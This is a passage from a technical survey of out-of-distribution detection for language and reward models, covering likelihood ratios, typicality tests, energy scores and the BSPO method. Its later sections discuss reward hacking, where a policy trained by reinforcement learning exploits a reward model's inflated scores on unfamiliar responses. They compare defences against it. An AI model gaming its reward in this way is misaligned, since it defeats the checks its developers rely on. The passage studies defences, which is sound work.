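Continuous data behave the same way. The density of a Gaussian is highest at its mean, but in 100 dimensions, with a variance of 1 in each, nearly all samples lie about 10 units from the mean. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, propose that this explains their earlier result. Images of house numbers would then, like the all-heads run, have a high likelihood but lie outside the region that contains nearly all of the model's samples.

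### Model error, entropy or a mistaken definition

There are several explanations of the paradox, and they differ on whether a better model would remove it.

The most obvious explanation is that the models fit their data poorly. If two datasets had no possible example in common, a perfect model of one would give every example from the other a likelihood of zero. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, favour another explanation but accept that real models are not perfect, so poor fit may be part of the problem. The argument seems weaker for text, because a plain sentence can belong to many datasets, and even a perfect model of one dataset would give some probability to text from another.

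Language models make some errors that perplexity cannot reveal. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that if a model predicts some long enough sequence accurately and confidently, there is another sequence with very low perplexity that the model gets wrong. The proof does not show that such sequences are common.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem's own explanation is entropy. When a model P scores data from another distribution Q, the average log-likelihood is

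−KL(Q ‖ P) − H(Q).

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q is from the model. The second, the entropy of Q, measures how varied the new data are and does not depend on the model. In the coin example, suppose Q is a coin that always lands heads. Its divergence from the 90% coin is 0.105 per toss and its entropy is 0, so the average log-likelihood is −0.105. Tosses of the 90% coin itself have a divergence of 0 but an entropy of 0.325, so their average is −0.325. The always-heads coin gets the higher average because its lower entropy more than offsets its divergence from the model.

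This explains why the reversal in images occurs in only one direction. Images of house numbers are simpler than pictures of animals and vehicles, so they presumably have lower entropy. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem did not measure the entropy, because it is hard to estimate for data with thousands of dimensions. They show mathematically that when the gap between the averages is large compared with the spread of log-likelihoods, the reversal also holds for most individual pairs.

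*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim, 2026) uses the entropy explanation to correct image models' likelihoods. The method perturbs each image before scoring it, and perturbs it more if it is unlike a stored set of familiar images. This raises the entropy of the unfamiliar images and restores the expected order, with familiar images scoring higher. However, the order was also restored when the model received only noise instead of the image, which suggests that much of the detection comes from the comparison with the stored set.

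Zhang and Wischik (2022) argue in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* that a high likelihood for unfamiliar data is not a paradox. In their example, a model has correctly learned a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If new data come from a normal distribution with the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.1, their average log-density under the model is higher by 0.495 because they stay close to the peak. They argue that low density is a good sign of an outlier, but that data from another distribution need not be outliers. Their objection also applies to the formal definition of OOD text as text for which p_ID(x) is below a cut-off, since a run of 1,000 heads is in-distribution by that definition.

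They propose to compare two densities instead:

LR(x) = p_out(x) / p_in(x),

where p_in generates the familiar data and p_out the unfamiliar data. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, no other test with the same false positive rate misses fewer examples from p_out. The same ratio therefore gives the best possible AUROC.

The coin example is evidence that model error is not the whole explanation, since the model of the coin is perfect and the test still fails. A better language model will not by itself make perplexity a reliable detector. The other two explanations complement each other, because entropy explains when a single likelihood will mislead and the ratio is a possible replacement for it. But the ratio depends on p_out, and a detector has to work before anyone knows what p_out is.

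### Likelihood ratios and the choice of background

In practice, a background model replaces p_out. The entropy of the new data affects both likelihoods equally, so it cancels in the average log-ratio, leaving only the two divergences. But the choice of background model determines which anomalies the ratio can detect.

Suppose the background for the 90% coin is a fair coin. It gives every sequence the same probability, so dividing by it doesn't change the ranking, and all heads still looks the most familiar. If the background is instead a coin that lands heads 99% of the time, the log-ratio, where a high value means OOD, is +95 for all heads and −144 for a normal run with 100 tails, so the test works on these two runs. But a run with 500 tails, which is also very abnormal, scores about −1,104 and looks extremely familiar, because that many tails is even less likely under the 99% coin than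 under the 90% coin.

For the genomes, Ren and colleagues trained a background model on the same sequences with typically 10–20% of the letters replaced at random. The replacements destroy the longer patterns that identify a class but preserve broad statistics such as the share of G and C. This approach assumes that background and content are independent, that both models predict the background equally well, and that the main model is more confident about the content.

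The likelihood ratio raised the AUROC from 0.626 to 0.755 on genomes and from 0.089 to 0.994 on clothing and digits. On genomes, it still misorders about a quarter of the pairs made up of one in-distribution and one OOD example. Ren and colleagues also used some OOD examples, from bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016, to decide how many letters to replace. Relative Mahalanobis distance also subtracts a background term, but it uses distances instead of log-likelihoods.

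Language models often come with a ready-made background. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, divide the likelihood under a pretrained model by the likelihood under the same model after fine-tuning on the familiar data. A high ratio means that fine-tuning did little to make the text more likely, or made it less likely. These are some of their AUROCs for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters:

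| Familiar text | Unfamiliar text | Likelihood | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Short film-review excerpts | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| Newsgroup posts | Long film reviews | 0.755 | 1.000 |
| Requests to an assistant | Requests of other types | 0.821 | 0.917 |
| Enron emails | Spam emails | 0.721 | 0.991 |
| Text messages | Spam text messages | 0.960 | 0.866 |

The first row exaggerates the advantage of the ratio. The likelihood here is the total for the whole text, and newsgroup posts are much longer than the excerpts, so nearly every post has a lower likelihood regardless of its topic. Perplexity would have been a fairer comparison. The emails and the requests to an assistant are better evidence that the ratio helps.

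The likelihood ratio did worse on text messages because spammers misspell words on purpose to avoid filters. The pretrained model also finds the misspellings improbable, so the ratio cancels out their effect, even though they are what makes the messages unusual. A larger Llama model, with 13 billion parameters, did even worse, scoring 0.810. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the background model on examples of spam, the smaller model reached 1.000, but developers can do this only for kinds of text they already know about.

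Zhang and colleagues also scored text that the models had written. MetaMath, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned to solve mathematical problems, often answers ordinary questions with pointless calculations. The test treated mathematical problems as familiar and general reading-comprehension questions as unfamiliar. The ratio for the question alone had an AUROC of 0.214. The ratio for MetaMath's answer had an AUROC of 0.638, or 0.739 when both models were given the question before scoring the answer. In the same test with a legal chatbot, the AUROC was 0.908 for the answer alone but 0.392 when the models were given the question first. Only the ratio for the answer alone stayed above 0.5 in every test, so it is the safer choice when there are no OOD examples to compare the versions on.

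Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, object that ratios of this kind require too much computation and assume that the base model covers every anomaly. The computation is less of a problem for a developer who already has both models, although both still have to process each output. The spam messages support the second objection. The ratio is also harder to use with checkers, because a reward model or guard model may output only a score or a label. The developer would then have to fine-tune a separate language model on the texts from the checker's training data.

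### Two-sided typicality tests

The other remedy keeps a single model but flags likelihoods that are too high as well as those that are too low. Nalisnick and colleagues turned the definition of a typical set into a test of a batch of M examples. It flags the batch if

| −(1/M) × Σ log p(x_m) − Ĥ | > ε,

where Ĥ is the average of −log p over the training set. To choose ε, they drew many batches at random from held-out familiar data and measured how far the average normally strays. They set the threshold so that about 1% of familiar batches would exceed it.

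With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and all batches of ten. With Glow trained on images of clothing, it flagged only 14% of batches of two digit images, but again all batches of ten.

This result is a problem for a checker, which usually has to judge one output at a time. *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Morningstar, Ham and colleagues, 2020) raises the same objection about batches. Although a long text contains many tokens to average over, as 1,000 tosses do, tokens depend on one another and normal texts differ in how predictable they are, so the range of acceptable perplexities may have to be wide.

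Opposite faults in a batch can also cancel out. *Open CDLM* gives an example with 512 texts, some repetitive and others stitched together at random. The repetitive texts have unusually low word entropy, meaning that they use a narrow range of words, and the stitched ones have unusually high entropy, so the average entropy of the whole set moved by only 0.11%. The average perplexity fell by 25.3%, which would look like an improvement to someone who took low perplexity as a sign of quality.

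A typicality test also fails when unfamiliar data happen to have normal likelihoods. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, a run of 900 heads followed by 100 tails has a perplexity of 1.38, the same as a normal run, because the likelihood depends only on the number of tails. Nalisnick and colleagues found real cases, including one with PixelCNN, an image generator. When it was trained on images of clothing, its likelihoods for images of printed letters overlapped almost perfectly with those for clothing. Even with 25 letters in each batch, the test flagged about 1% of the batches, no better than its false alarm rate. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem explain that the test accounts for the entropy of the familiar data but not of the incoming data, so a difference in entropy can offset a difference in content.

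Morningstar and colleagues therefore measure several properties of each example and fit a density estimator to their values on the training data. An example is suspicious if its combination of values is rare, whether its likelihood is high or low. In the coin example, measuring the longest run of tails as well would reveal the 100 consecutive tails. The test still depends on someone choosing a measurement that the anomaly changes. Ganguly and colleagues apply the idea to language by looking for typical positions among text embeddings instead of using likelihood.

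### Changes of style and changes of meaning

A classifier's confidence in its own label is another alternative to likelihood, and it avoids the problem of background words almost by construction. In Arora and colleagues' analysis, background features are equally common under every label and semantic features are not. If the two groups are independent, the probability of a label y satisfies

p(y | x) ∝ p(semantic features | y) × p(y).

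A text's likelihood depends on both its meaning and background features such as style, so a change in either affects it. But ordinary variation in style can hide a small change in meaning. In a likelihood ratio, the background features cancel.

The results on real text mostly fit this reasoning. Perplexity separated Yelp reviews from short film reviews almost perfectly, while low confidence had an AUROC of 0.575. When four categories of encyclopedia entries were the reference set and ten others were OOD, low confidence scored 0.888 and perplexity 0.754. Perplexity scored lower than low confidence on only one of the twelve background shifts, with 0.680 against 0.765.

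The division is less clear for larger models. When Arora and colleagues replaced their classifier with one about three times the size, the new model's confidence was much better at detecting a change from film reviews to Yelp reviews. They suspect that the larger classifier had also learned some background features.

A classifier's confidence fails to reveal unfamiliar text when the classifier relies on a shortcut. In one test set, the sentences in each pair shared most of their words, but the first did not imply the second. Shared words were a good sign of implication in the training data, so the classifier was confidently wrong, and low confidence scored only 0.550 as a way to detect these pairs. Perplexity scored 0.983, apparently because the pairs came from a few rigid templates. A guard model that has learned that tool calls are safe could be just as confident about the false playlist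 report.

Perplexity and low confidence were both poor at detecting film reviews that people had edited as little as possible to reverse the opinion, scoring 0.535 and 0.637 respectively. A simple word-count classifier trained on examples of the edited reviews scored 0.775, so the wording contained some evidence of the change.

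## An energy score computed from a reward model

A classifier produces a number for each possible label, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. These probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so logits of 10 and 2 give the same probabilities as logits of 5 and −3. This means you can't tell from the classifier's confidence in its label whether the logits were large or small overall.

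Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps this information. For an input x with logits f_1(x) to f_K(x), the energy is

E(x) = −log Σ exp(f_c(x)),

where the sum runs over the K labels. The largest logit dominates the sum, so the energy is about −10 for the first pair of logits above and −5 for the second. A high energy marks an input as OOD. In one example, a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 had a confidence of 1.0 on a familiar picture and 0.99 on a house number, which are almost impossible to tell apart. The energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

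Training a classifier tends to lower the energy of familiar inputs. Suppose there are two labels and the classifier gives the correct one a probability of 0.9. A small training step raises the correct logit in proportion to the remaining 0.1 and lowers the other logit by the same amount. The drop in energy is the sum of these changes, each weighted by its label's probability, so it is proportional to 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.08. Training repeats such steps only on familiar inputs. An unfamiliar input probably has fewer of the features that raise any logit, so its energy stays higher.

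Training does not guarantee this, because adding the same constant to all of an input's logits leaves the loss unchanged. The case for the score is therefore mostly empirical. Liu and colleagues tested six sets of unfamiliar images with a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar ones. Using energy instead of confidence cut the share of unfamiliar images accepted from 51.0% to 33.0% on average. AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919 on average, and it fell on two of the six sets, including the house numbers. Energy is still a common baseline for image classifiers, for example in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant diseases.

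### Two rewards in place of logits

Most reward models learn from pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the one that people preferred. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns the two rewards into a probability. If y_w is the preferred response to a prompt x and y_l the other, then

P(y_w preferred | x) = σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ),

where r is the reward and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The training loss is −log P. Rewards of 1 and 0 give the preferred response a probability of 0.731 and a loss of 0.313. If training widens the gap to 3, the probability rises to 0.953 and the loss falls to 0.049.

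This probability is also the softmax of the two rewards. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, therefore treated the two responses as the labels of a classifier and computed

S = −log( exp(r(x, y_0)) + exp(r(x, y_1)) ).

They chose energy because it needs only the rewards. A developer who uses somebody else's reward model may not be able to see its embeddings, which rules out the Mahalanobis distance, and may not know what data it was trained on.

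### Translated prompts and translated summaries

LeVine and colleagues tested a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project, on pairs of English summaries. The pairs came from a dataset that was also part of the model's training. To create a shift, they machine-translated the prompts (the texts to be summarised), the summaries or both into French, German and Spanish. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the preferred summary got the higher reward, so guessing would score 50%. The results, averaged over the three languages, were:

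| Prompt | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC of energy | FPR95 of energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% | – | – |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% | 0.631 | 71.5% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% | 0.728 | 71.5% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% | 0.771 | 60.2% |

Translating the summaries did much more damage than translating the prompts, and the energy score also detected translated summaries more often. But detection was weak in every case. If FPR95 here is the share of OOD pairs accepted as in-distribution, as it is for Liu and colleagues, the detector would catch fewer than 30% of pairs with translated summaries.

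Later work supports the finding that unfamiliar responses make reward models less reliable. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained reward models to imitate the preferences of another reward model, whose rankings they treated as correct. On new prompts, the rank correlation between a standard Bradley–Terry model and the correct ranking was 0.705. It fell to 0.587 when the responses also came from language models that had written none of the training data.

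The accuracy figures for translated text are out of date, however. *M-RewardBench* (2024) found reward models significantly worse outside English, but in a 2026 test across 23 languages, accuracy often exceeded 90%. Small changes in wording or format can still reduce accuracy. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) noticed that in a popular test of reward models, every preferred answer to a mathematical problem gave its result in a box and every rejected answer gave it under a heading. When they swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from over 95% to as low as 73%. A novelty detector might well miss the swap, since both formats are familiar and only their pairing with right and wrong answers has changed.

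### Overconfidence on slightly unfamiliar responses

The calibration error in the table measures how much a reward model's confidence differs from its accuracy. The confidence is the Bradley–Terry probability of the response with the higher reward. LeVine and colleagues sorted the comparisons into ten bins by confidence, took the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaged the differences, weighting each bin by its number of comparisons. Suppose half the comparisons have a confidence of 0.6 and the model gets 60% of them right, while the other half have a confidence of 0.9 and it gets 70% right. The error is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, or 10%.

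Translation gives only one size of shift. To vary the size, LeVine and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced words at random, with a probability they raised in steps. At 25%, "whether this relationship can be fixed" became "whether this juryman vasty relationship can be trombidiid". As they garbled the responses more, the model's accuracy fell early, but its confidence did not drop until later. The model was therefore most overconfident on near-OOD responses. On far-OOD responses it was better calibrated than on familiar ones.

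Good calibration on nonsense is of little use, because a model can achieve it by guessing with confidence near 50%. LeVine and colleagues also point out that the original preference labels may no longer apply to heavily garbled text. The near-OOD result matters more in practice. The translated summaries behaved like text with about 15% of its words disturbed, which LeVine and colleagues attribute to the many languages in the model's pretraining data. Energy was worse at detecting small disturbances, where the model was most overconfident, than large ones.

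Some of the miscalibration is easy to correct on familiar data. *WildReward* (2026) used half of a test set to fit two numbers that convert the gap between rewards into a confidence, and measured an error of 2.76% on the other half. Whether such a correction survives a shift seems to depend on the model and the shift. In *Know What You Don't Know* (2025), uncorrected reward models that score the steps of a solution overestimated the chance of success, especially on harder problems and on solutions from weaker language models. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports a better outcome for a language model judge that was calibrated on answers from four other models and then used to train a policy. Over 100 training steps, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy, so the judge only slightly underestimated accuracy as the answers changed.

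### What preference training leaves undetermined

The formulas give reasons to doubt that energy should work on a reward model at all. This is an argument from the mathematics, not an experimental result. If m is the mean of the two rewards and d is the gap between them, the score can be rewritten as

S = −m − log( e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) ).

Bradley–Terry training determines d but not m. Rewards of 1 and 0 have an energy of −1.31, and rewards of 6 and 5 have an energy of −6.31, but the gap is 1 in both cases, so the preference probability and the training loss are the same. Adding a constant to the rewards doesn't change the loss, even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt, as long as it is the same for every response to a given prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) says that a single reward has "no intrinsic probabilistic meaning".

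A classifier's loss has the same blind spot, so this objection applies to both cases. The more serious difference is that a classifier's logit rises when an input resembles the training examples of some label, whereas a reward rises when a response seems better. If rewards of 1 and 0 become 6 and 0, the energy falls from −1.31 to −6.00, and the pair looks much more familiar even though the model may only have overrated one of the responses. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes reward hacking as the result of OOD responses that receive inflated rewards. An energy score would tend to classify those responses as in-distribution, because inflated rewards lower the energy.

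The problem is even clearer when there is only one response to check, as is usual once a system is in use. The sum then has a single term, so the energy is −log(e^r) = −r, and flagging high energy is the same as flagging low reward.

LeVine and colleagues nevertheless found that energy detected garbled text better than the model's confidence did. Confidence depends only on the size of d, so the advantage must come from m, which training leaves free. The most likely reason is that garbled summaries are bad and get low rewards. A French summary of an English text might also deserve a lower reward, but the language mismatch can't be the whole explanation, since detection was best when the text and summary were in the same foreign language.

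Developers can partly constrain m. Hong and colleagues add a penalty that pulls the sum of the rewards in each training batch towards zero, which made their reward models more reliable on new prompts and responses. The penalty stops all the rewards from drifting up or down together, but they still measure quality rather than familiarity.

### Languages in which energy would point the wrong way

*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence on this argument, although it did not test energy. It gave four reward models the same prompts and responses in 23 languages, using professional translations. This is the 2026 test in which accuracy often exceeded 90%, but the models still gave higher rewards in languages that are rarer on the web, and the lowest average reward in English.

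To measure how unfamiliar each language was, Zhou and colleagues added up the negative log-probabilities of a response's tokens under the language model from which each reward model was built. Across languages, the rank correlation between this total and the average reward was 0.81. (The average per token, which perplexity uses, barely differed between languages. Less familiar languages are harder to predict, but the software that divides text into tokens also splits them into more pieces, and the two effects cancel.)

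Since energy falls as rewards rise, an energy score would have rated the less familiar languages as more familiar. In one set of safety tests, Skywork-Reward's median reward was −22.06 in English and −13.45 in Hindi. Two responses that each received the median reward would have an energy of 21.37 in English and 12.76 in Hindi, so a threshold on energy would flag the English pair first.

This is the reverse of what LeVine and colleagues found when they translated both prompts and summaries. The two studies used different reward models, and machine translation may have lowered the quality of the text in the earlier one. Within a single language, Zhou and colleagues found no consistent relationship between a response's predictability and its reward. Less predictable responses to ordinary chat prompts mostly got lower rewards, which would help an energy detector, but this varied between models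 and types of task. A developer would therefore need examples of the unfamiliar text to check whether each kind of shift raises or lowers the rewards from each reward model.

### Where the score may still be useful

Energy takes very little computation and works on a reward model that returns only numbers. Setting the threshold still requires some familiar response pairs, but not the original training data. Energy can show that rewards have dropped across a stream of response pairs, which is a reason to inspect them, though the cause could be poor quality rather than novelty. Low energy should not be treated as grounds for approving a response.

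Developers with more access have used other signals. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) trains several reward models and treats disagreement between their rewards as a sign of OOD text. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) gives a reward model a second output, trained to label a response as ID or OOD. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) measures distances inside the reward model.

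A reward model that stays fixed while the policy changes can keep reinforcing the same wrong preferences. *Outlier-Aware Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (Srivastava, Nalli and colleagues, 2025), a workshop paper, uses an energy-based score to decide where to use a limited number of new labels. The score picks out pairs that the reward model may have misjudged, a more trusted source gives the correct preference, and both the reward model and the policy are updated. Srivastava and colleagues report that the reward model improved on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and that the policy improved on general benchmarks, including MT-Bench, a test of conversation.

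Using energy to choose pairs for relabelling is safer than using it to approve outputs, because a false alarm leads only to one unnecessary label. But new labels would probably help however the pairs were chosen, so energy has to be compared with choosing the same number of pairs at random or by the smallest gap between rewards. With the plain two-reward formula, a pair with rewards of −2 and −2 has an energy of 1.31 and would be relabelled well before a pair with rewards of 6 and 0. If the 6 came from reward hacking, the pair most in need of a new label would be among the last to get one.

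## A reward model that also predicts tokens

In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues train the reward model to also predict the next token of the responses in its own training data, whereas an energy score is a measure of familiarity computed from the rewards themselves. Their method, Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization (BSPO), treats a response as OOD if it contains even one token that the training data would almost never contain at that point, and uses this test to steer the policy during training.

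In reinforcement learning terms, each token is an action, a, and the prompt plus the tokens so far is the state, s. The distribution of next tokens in the reward model's training data is the behaviour policy, β(a | s). The name comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed record of past actions and cannot reliably judge actions missing from that record. A token is supported if β(a | s) > 0, and a response is supported if all its tokens are.

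### Two outputs from one network

Developers usually build a reward model by taking a pretrained language model and replacing its last layer, which predicts tokens, with one that outputs a single number. ScoreLM, the reward model in BSPO, has both layers on top of the same network. Training minimises a joint loss:

L = −E[ log σ( R(x, y_w) − R(x, y_l) ) ] − α × E[ log β(a_t | x, a_0, …, a_{t−1}) ].

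The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss on preference pairs, and the second is the ordinary language-modelling loss on the same dataset. Dai and colleagues set α to 0.01, so the preference loss dominates. If the two rewards are 1 and 0 and the average token loss is 2, the terms are 0.313 and 0.02.

Although ScoreLM also learns to predict tokens, it predicted preferences about as well as a standard reward model at three sizes, from 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters. It also avoids the separate language model that a likelihood ratio would need. But a developer has to train the reward model this way from the start, or at least have its training data.

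### A threshold in place of zero

Taken literally, the definition of support includes every token, because a softmax gives each one a probability above zero. The implementation therefore counts a token as supported only if its predicted probability exceeds a threshold, ε_β, which Dai and colleagues set to 0.0001.

This rule depends on the least likely token, whereas perplexity averages over all tokens. Suppose a response has 20 tokens, 19 with a probability of 0.5 and one with a probability of 0.00001. Its perplexity is about 3.4. Another response has 20 tokens with a probability of 0.2 each, so its perplexity is 5. The second response is stranger by perplexity, but only the first contains an unsupported token.

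Dai and colleagues tried five thresholds, from 10^−3 down to 10^−7. The middle three all prevented reward hacking, while the policy improved more slowly with the highest and lowest. They suggest that the highest threshold rejects some acceptable tokens and the lowest accepts some strange ones.

### Agreement with the gold model

Measuring reward hacking properly would require people to rate responses throughout training. Like most researchers on this subject, Dai and colleagues instead used a larger reward model, called the gold model, built from Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. They used it to label 30,000 preference pairs and trained the smaller reward models on those labels. They count it as reward hacking when a policy's reward from the small model rises while its reward from the gold model falls.

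To test whether support predicts mistakes, they trained a policy with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and kept all the responses it wrote along the way. They paired each one with the starting policy's response to the same prompt, then checked whether the small reward model preferred the same response as the gold model. They did this three times with different random seeds:

| Run | Agreement, supported responses | Agreement, unsupported responses |
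|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.9% | 58.1% |
| 2 | 71.6% | 62.3% |
| 3 | 74.8% | 59.0% |

Agreement on supported responses was close to the reward model's accuracy on its ordinary test set. On unsupported responses, it was not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and the share of these responses grew during training. The gap in agreement averaged about 14 percentage points and was largest in the first run, the one in the paper's main text.

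The flag is informative, but it misses some of the reward model's mistakes and flags many correct judgements. If the first run had produced equal numbers of supported and unsupported responses, flagging the unsupported ones would have caught about 64% of the mistakes, but the reward model would have ranked 58% of the flagged pairs correctly.

It is also unclear how much of the gap comes from unfamiliar tokens. Unsupported responses were more common late in training, when the policy had had more time to find the reward model's errors. PPO's responses also grew much longer, so each had more chances to include a rare token. The gold model, too, learned from a limited set of preference pairs, so a response unlike the small model's training data may also be unlike the gold model's. When the two models score such a response differently, the gold model isn't necessarily right.

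### Lowering the value of unsupported tokens

When a response is flagged, BSPO penalises the unsupported token. A simple alternative, lowering the reward of the whole response, would automatically penalise the other tokens too.

Reinforcement learning assigns each token a value, Q(s, a), which is the total reward the policy can expect if it writes that token and then continues as usual. The standard way to estimate this is to apply the following update repeatedly:

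Q(s, a) ← r(s, a) + γ × E[ Q(s′, a′) ].

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the text with the new token added, a′ is the policy's next token, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. BSPO keeps this update for supported tokens. For unsupported ones it sets

Q(s, a) = Q_min = r_min / (1 − γ),

where r_min is the lowest possible reward.

In practice, a separate network called the critic estimates one value for each partial text, and BSPO trains it to give −15 to any text that ends in an unsupported token. Suppose a partial text has a value of 2. A supported token that raises the value to 3 has an advantage of +1, so training makes it more likely. An unsupported token has an advantage of −15 − 2 = −17, even if the reward model would give the finished response a very high reward.

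That is the simplest case, but PPO normally also adds the changes in value at later tokens, with weights that shrink by a factor of λ at each step. If the next token is supported and the value returns to 3, the change of +18 offsets the penalty. With λ at 0.5 and no discounting, the unsupported token's advantage is −17 + 9 = −8. With λ at 0.95, it is about +0.1, so the penalty on that token disappears. The method may therefore be more sensitive to λ than the formula for Q suggests. In Dai and colleagues' runs, the penalty was evidently strong enough, because the number of unsupported tokens per response stayed low throughout training. Under the older methods, that number rose sharply as reward hacking set in.

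Dai and colleagues prove that the modified update converges to a single set of values, and that a policy which always picks the highest-valued token keeps improving until it is the best policy that uses only supported tokens. Supported tokens keep exactly their standard values only if the policy never picks an unsupported token. Otherwise, a supported token can lose value because the policy might follow it with an unsupported one.

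The proofs assume that γ is below 1, that β has true zeros, and that the values are exact for every possible partial text. They also assume that the policy switches immediately to the best token after every partial text, whereas PPO takes small steps with approximate networks. One step of the convergence proof requires the policy to reach every partial text with nonzero probability, which a policy that always picks a single best token cannot do. "Best" means best according to the reward model, so the theorem doesn't prevent the policy from choosing a supported response that the reward model overrates.

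### Distance from the starting policy

The more common guard against reward hacking is a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the usual estimate of the penalty for each token as

ν × ( log π(a | s) − log π_ref(a | s) ),

where π is the current policy, π_ref is a fixed reference policy, often the one that training started from, and ν sets the strength. The penalty measures how far the policy has moved, and the reward model's training data don't appear in the formula. If training raises a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.5, the penalty is 3.91ν, even if the token is common in the reward model's data at that point. If training raises another token from 0.2 to 0.4, the penalty is only 0.69ν, even if the reward model's data never contain it there. The penalty works as an indirect guard when the starting policy writes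 text much like the reward model's training data, since staying near one then means staying near the other.

Evidence that the penalty helps is mixed. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that with an ordinary reward model, a policy trained with the penalty did much better than one trained without it. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports no improvement from the penalty and omits it by default. The penalty also limits how much a policy can learn. *DAPO* (2025), a system for training models to reason at length, drops it because these models have to move far from where they started. DAPO checks answers against a rule, so it doesn't need the penalty to protect a learned reward model.

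### Comparisons with KL penalties and ensembles

Dai and colleagues compared BSPO with plain PPO, a KL penalty, a cap on the reward, and two kinds of ensemble, each made of four reward models. One ensemble uses the lowest of the four rewards, and the other uses their average minus a penalty for disagreement. With BSPO, the gold reward kept rising for all three sizes of reward model, while most of the other methods still showed reward hacking. It also kept rising at distances from the starting policy where runs with a KL penalty had already begun to fail. The paper shows these results as curves and doesn't give numbers for the size of the differences.

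It does give numbers for a test in which GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, replaced the gold model as judge. These are the shares of comparisons that each policy won against the starting policy:

| Method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| Ensemble, lowest reward | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

In direct comparisons after 158 steps, BSPO beat the ensemble 56.8% of the time. This result is useful evidence because GPT-4o did not produce the labels for the reward model in this test. However, the test did not include a KL penalty.

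An independent comparison was less favourable. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, wrote their own version of BSPO and tested it on summaries of Reddit posts and on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. The table shows how often a gold model preferred the policy's response to a reference response:

| Task and policy | Before training | KL penalty | Ensemble | BSPO |
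|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 40.4% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 78.3% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 50.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 63.1% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 31.3% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 43.8% |

BSPO was clearly better than the KL penalty for the two smaller summarisers and clearly worse for the two larger ones. It left both instruction-following policies worse than before training, although Dai and colleagues had reported steady improvement on AlpacaFarm. The results for the larger summarisers and the instruction-following policies come from one run each, and Ono and colleagues' version of BSPO may differ from the original in ways that affect the results. They also switched from a dedicated reward model to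 GPT-4.1 Nano as the gold model for the larger policies.

The set-up also suited the KL penalty. Ono and colleagues trained the reward model on responses written by the starting policy, so staying near the starting policy also meant staying near the reward model's data. Dai and colleagues' argument for BSPO is strongest when the starting policy is far from that data. But the smaller summarisers had the same set-up and BSPO won there, so the set-up can't explain the reversal by itself.

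The KL penalty was not dependable either. For Pythia 1B, the win rate with the penalty averaged 55.8% at its best point during training, then fell to 21.0% by the end. Stopping the KL-penalty run at its best point would have beaten BSPO's final 40.4%, but a developer without a gold model would have trouble knowing when to stop. BSPO took 9.9 seconds per training step for this model, compared with 7.5 for the KL penalty.

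The size of BSPO's advantage depends on the judge. When Ono and colleagues rescored the Pythia 1B summaries with Gemma 3, a model unrelated to the others in the experiment, BSPO's win rate fell from 40.4% to 21.9%. It still ranked above the KL penalty (13.3%) and the ensemble (3.5%).

### Rare words and familiar nonsense

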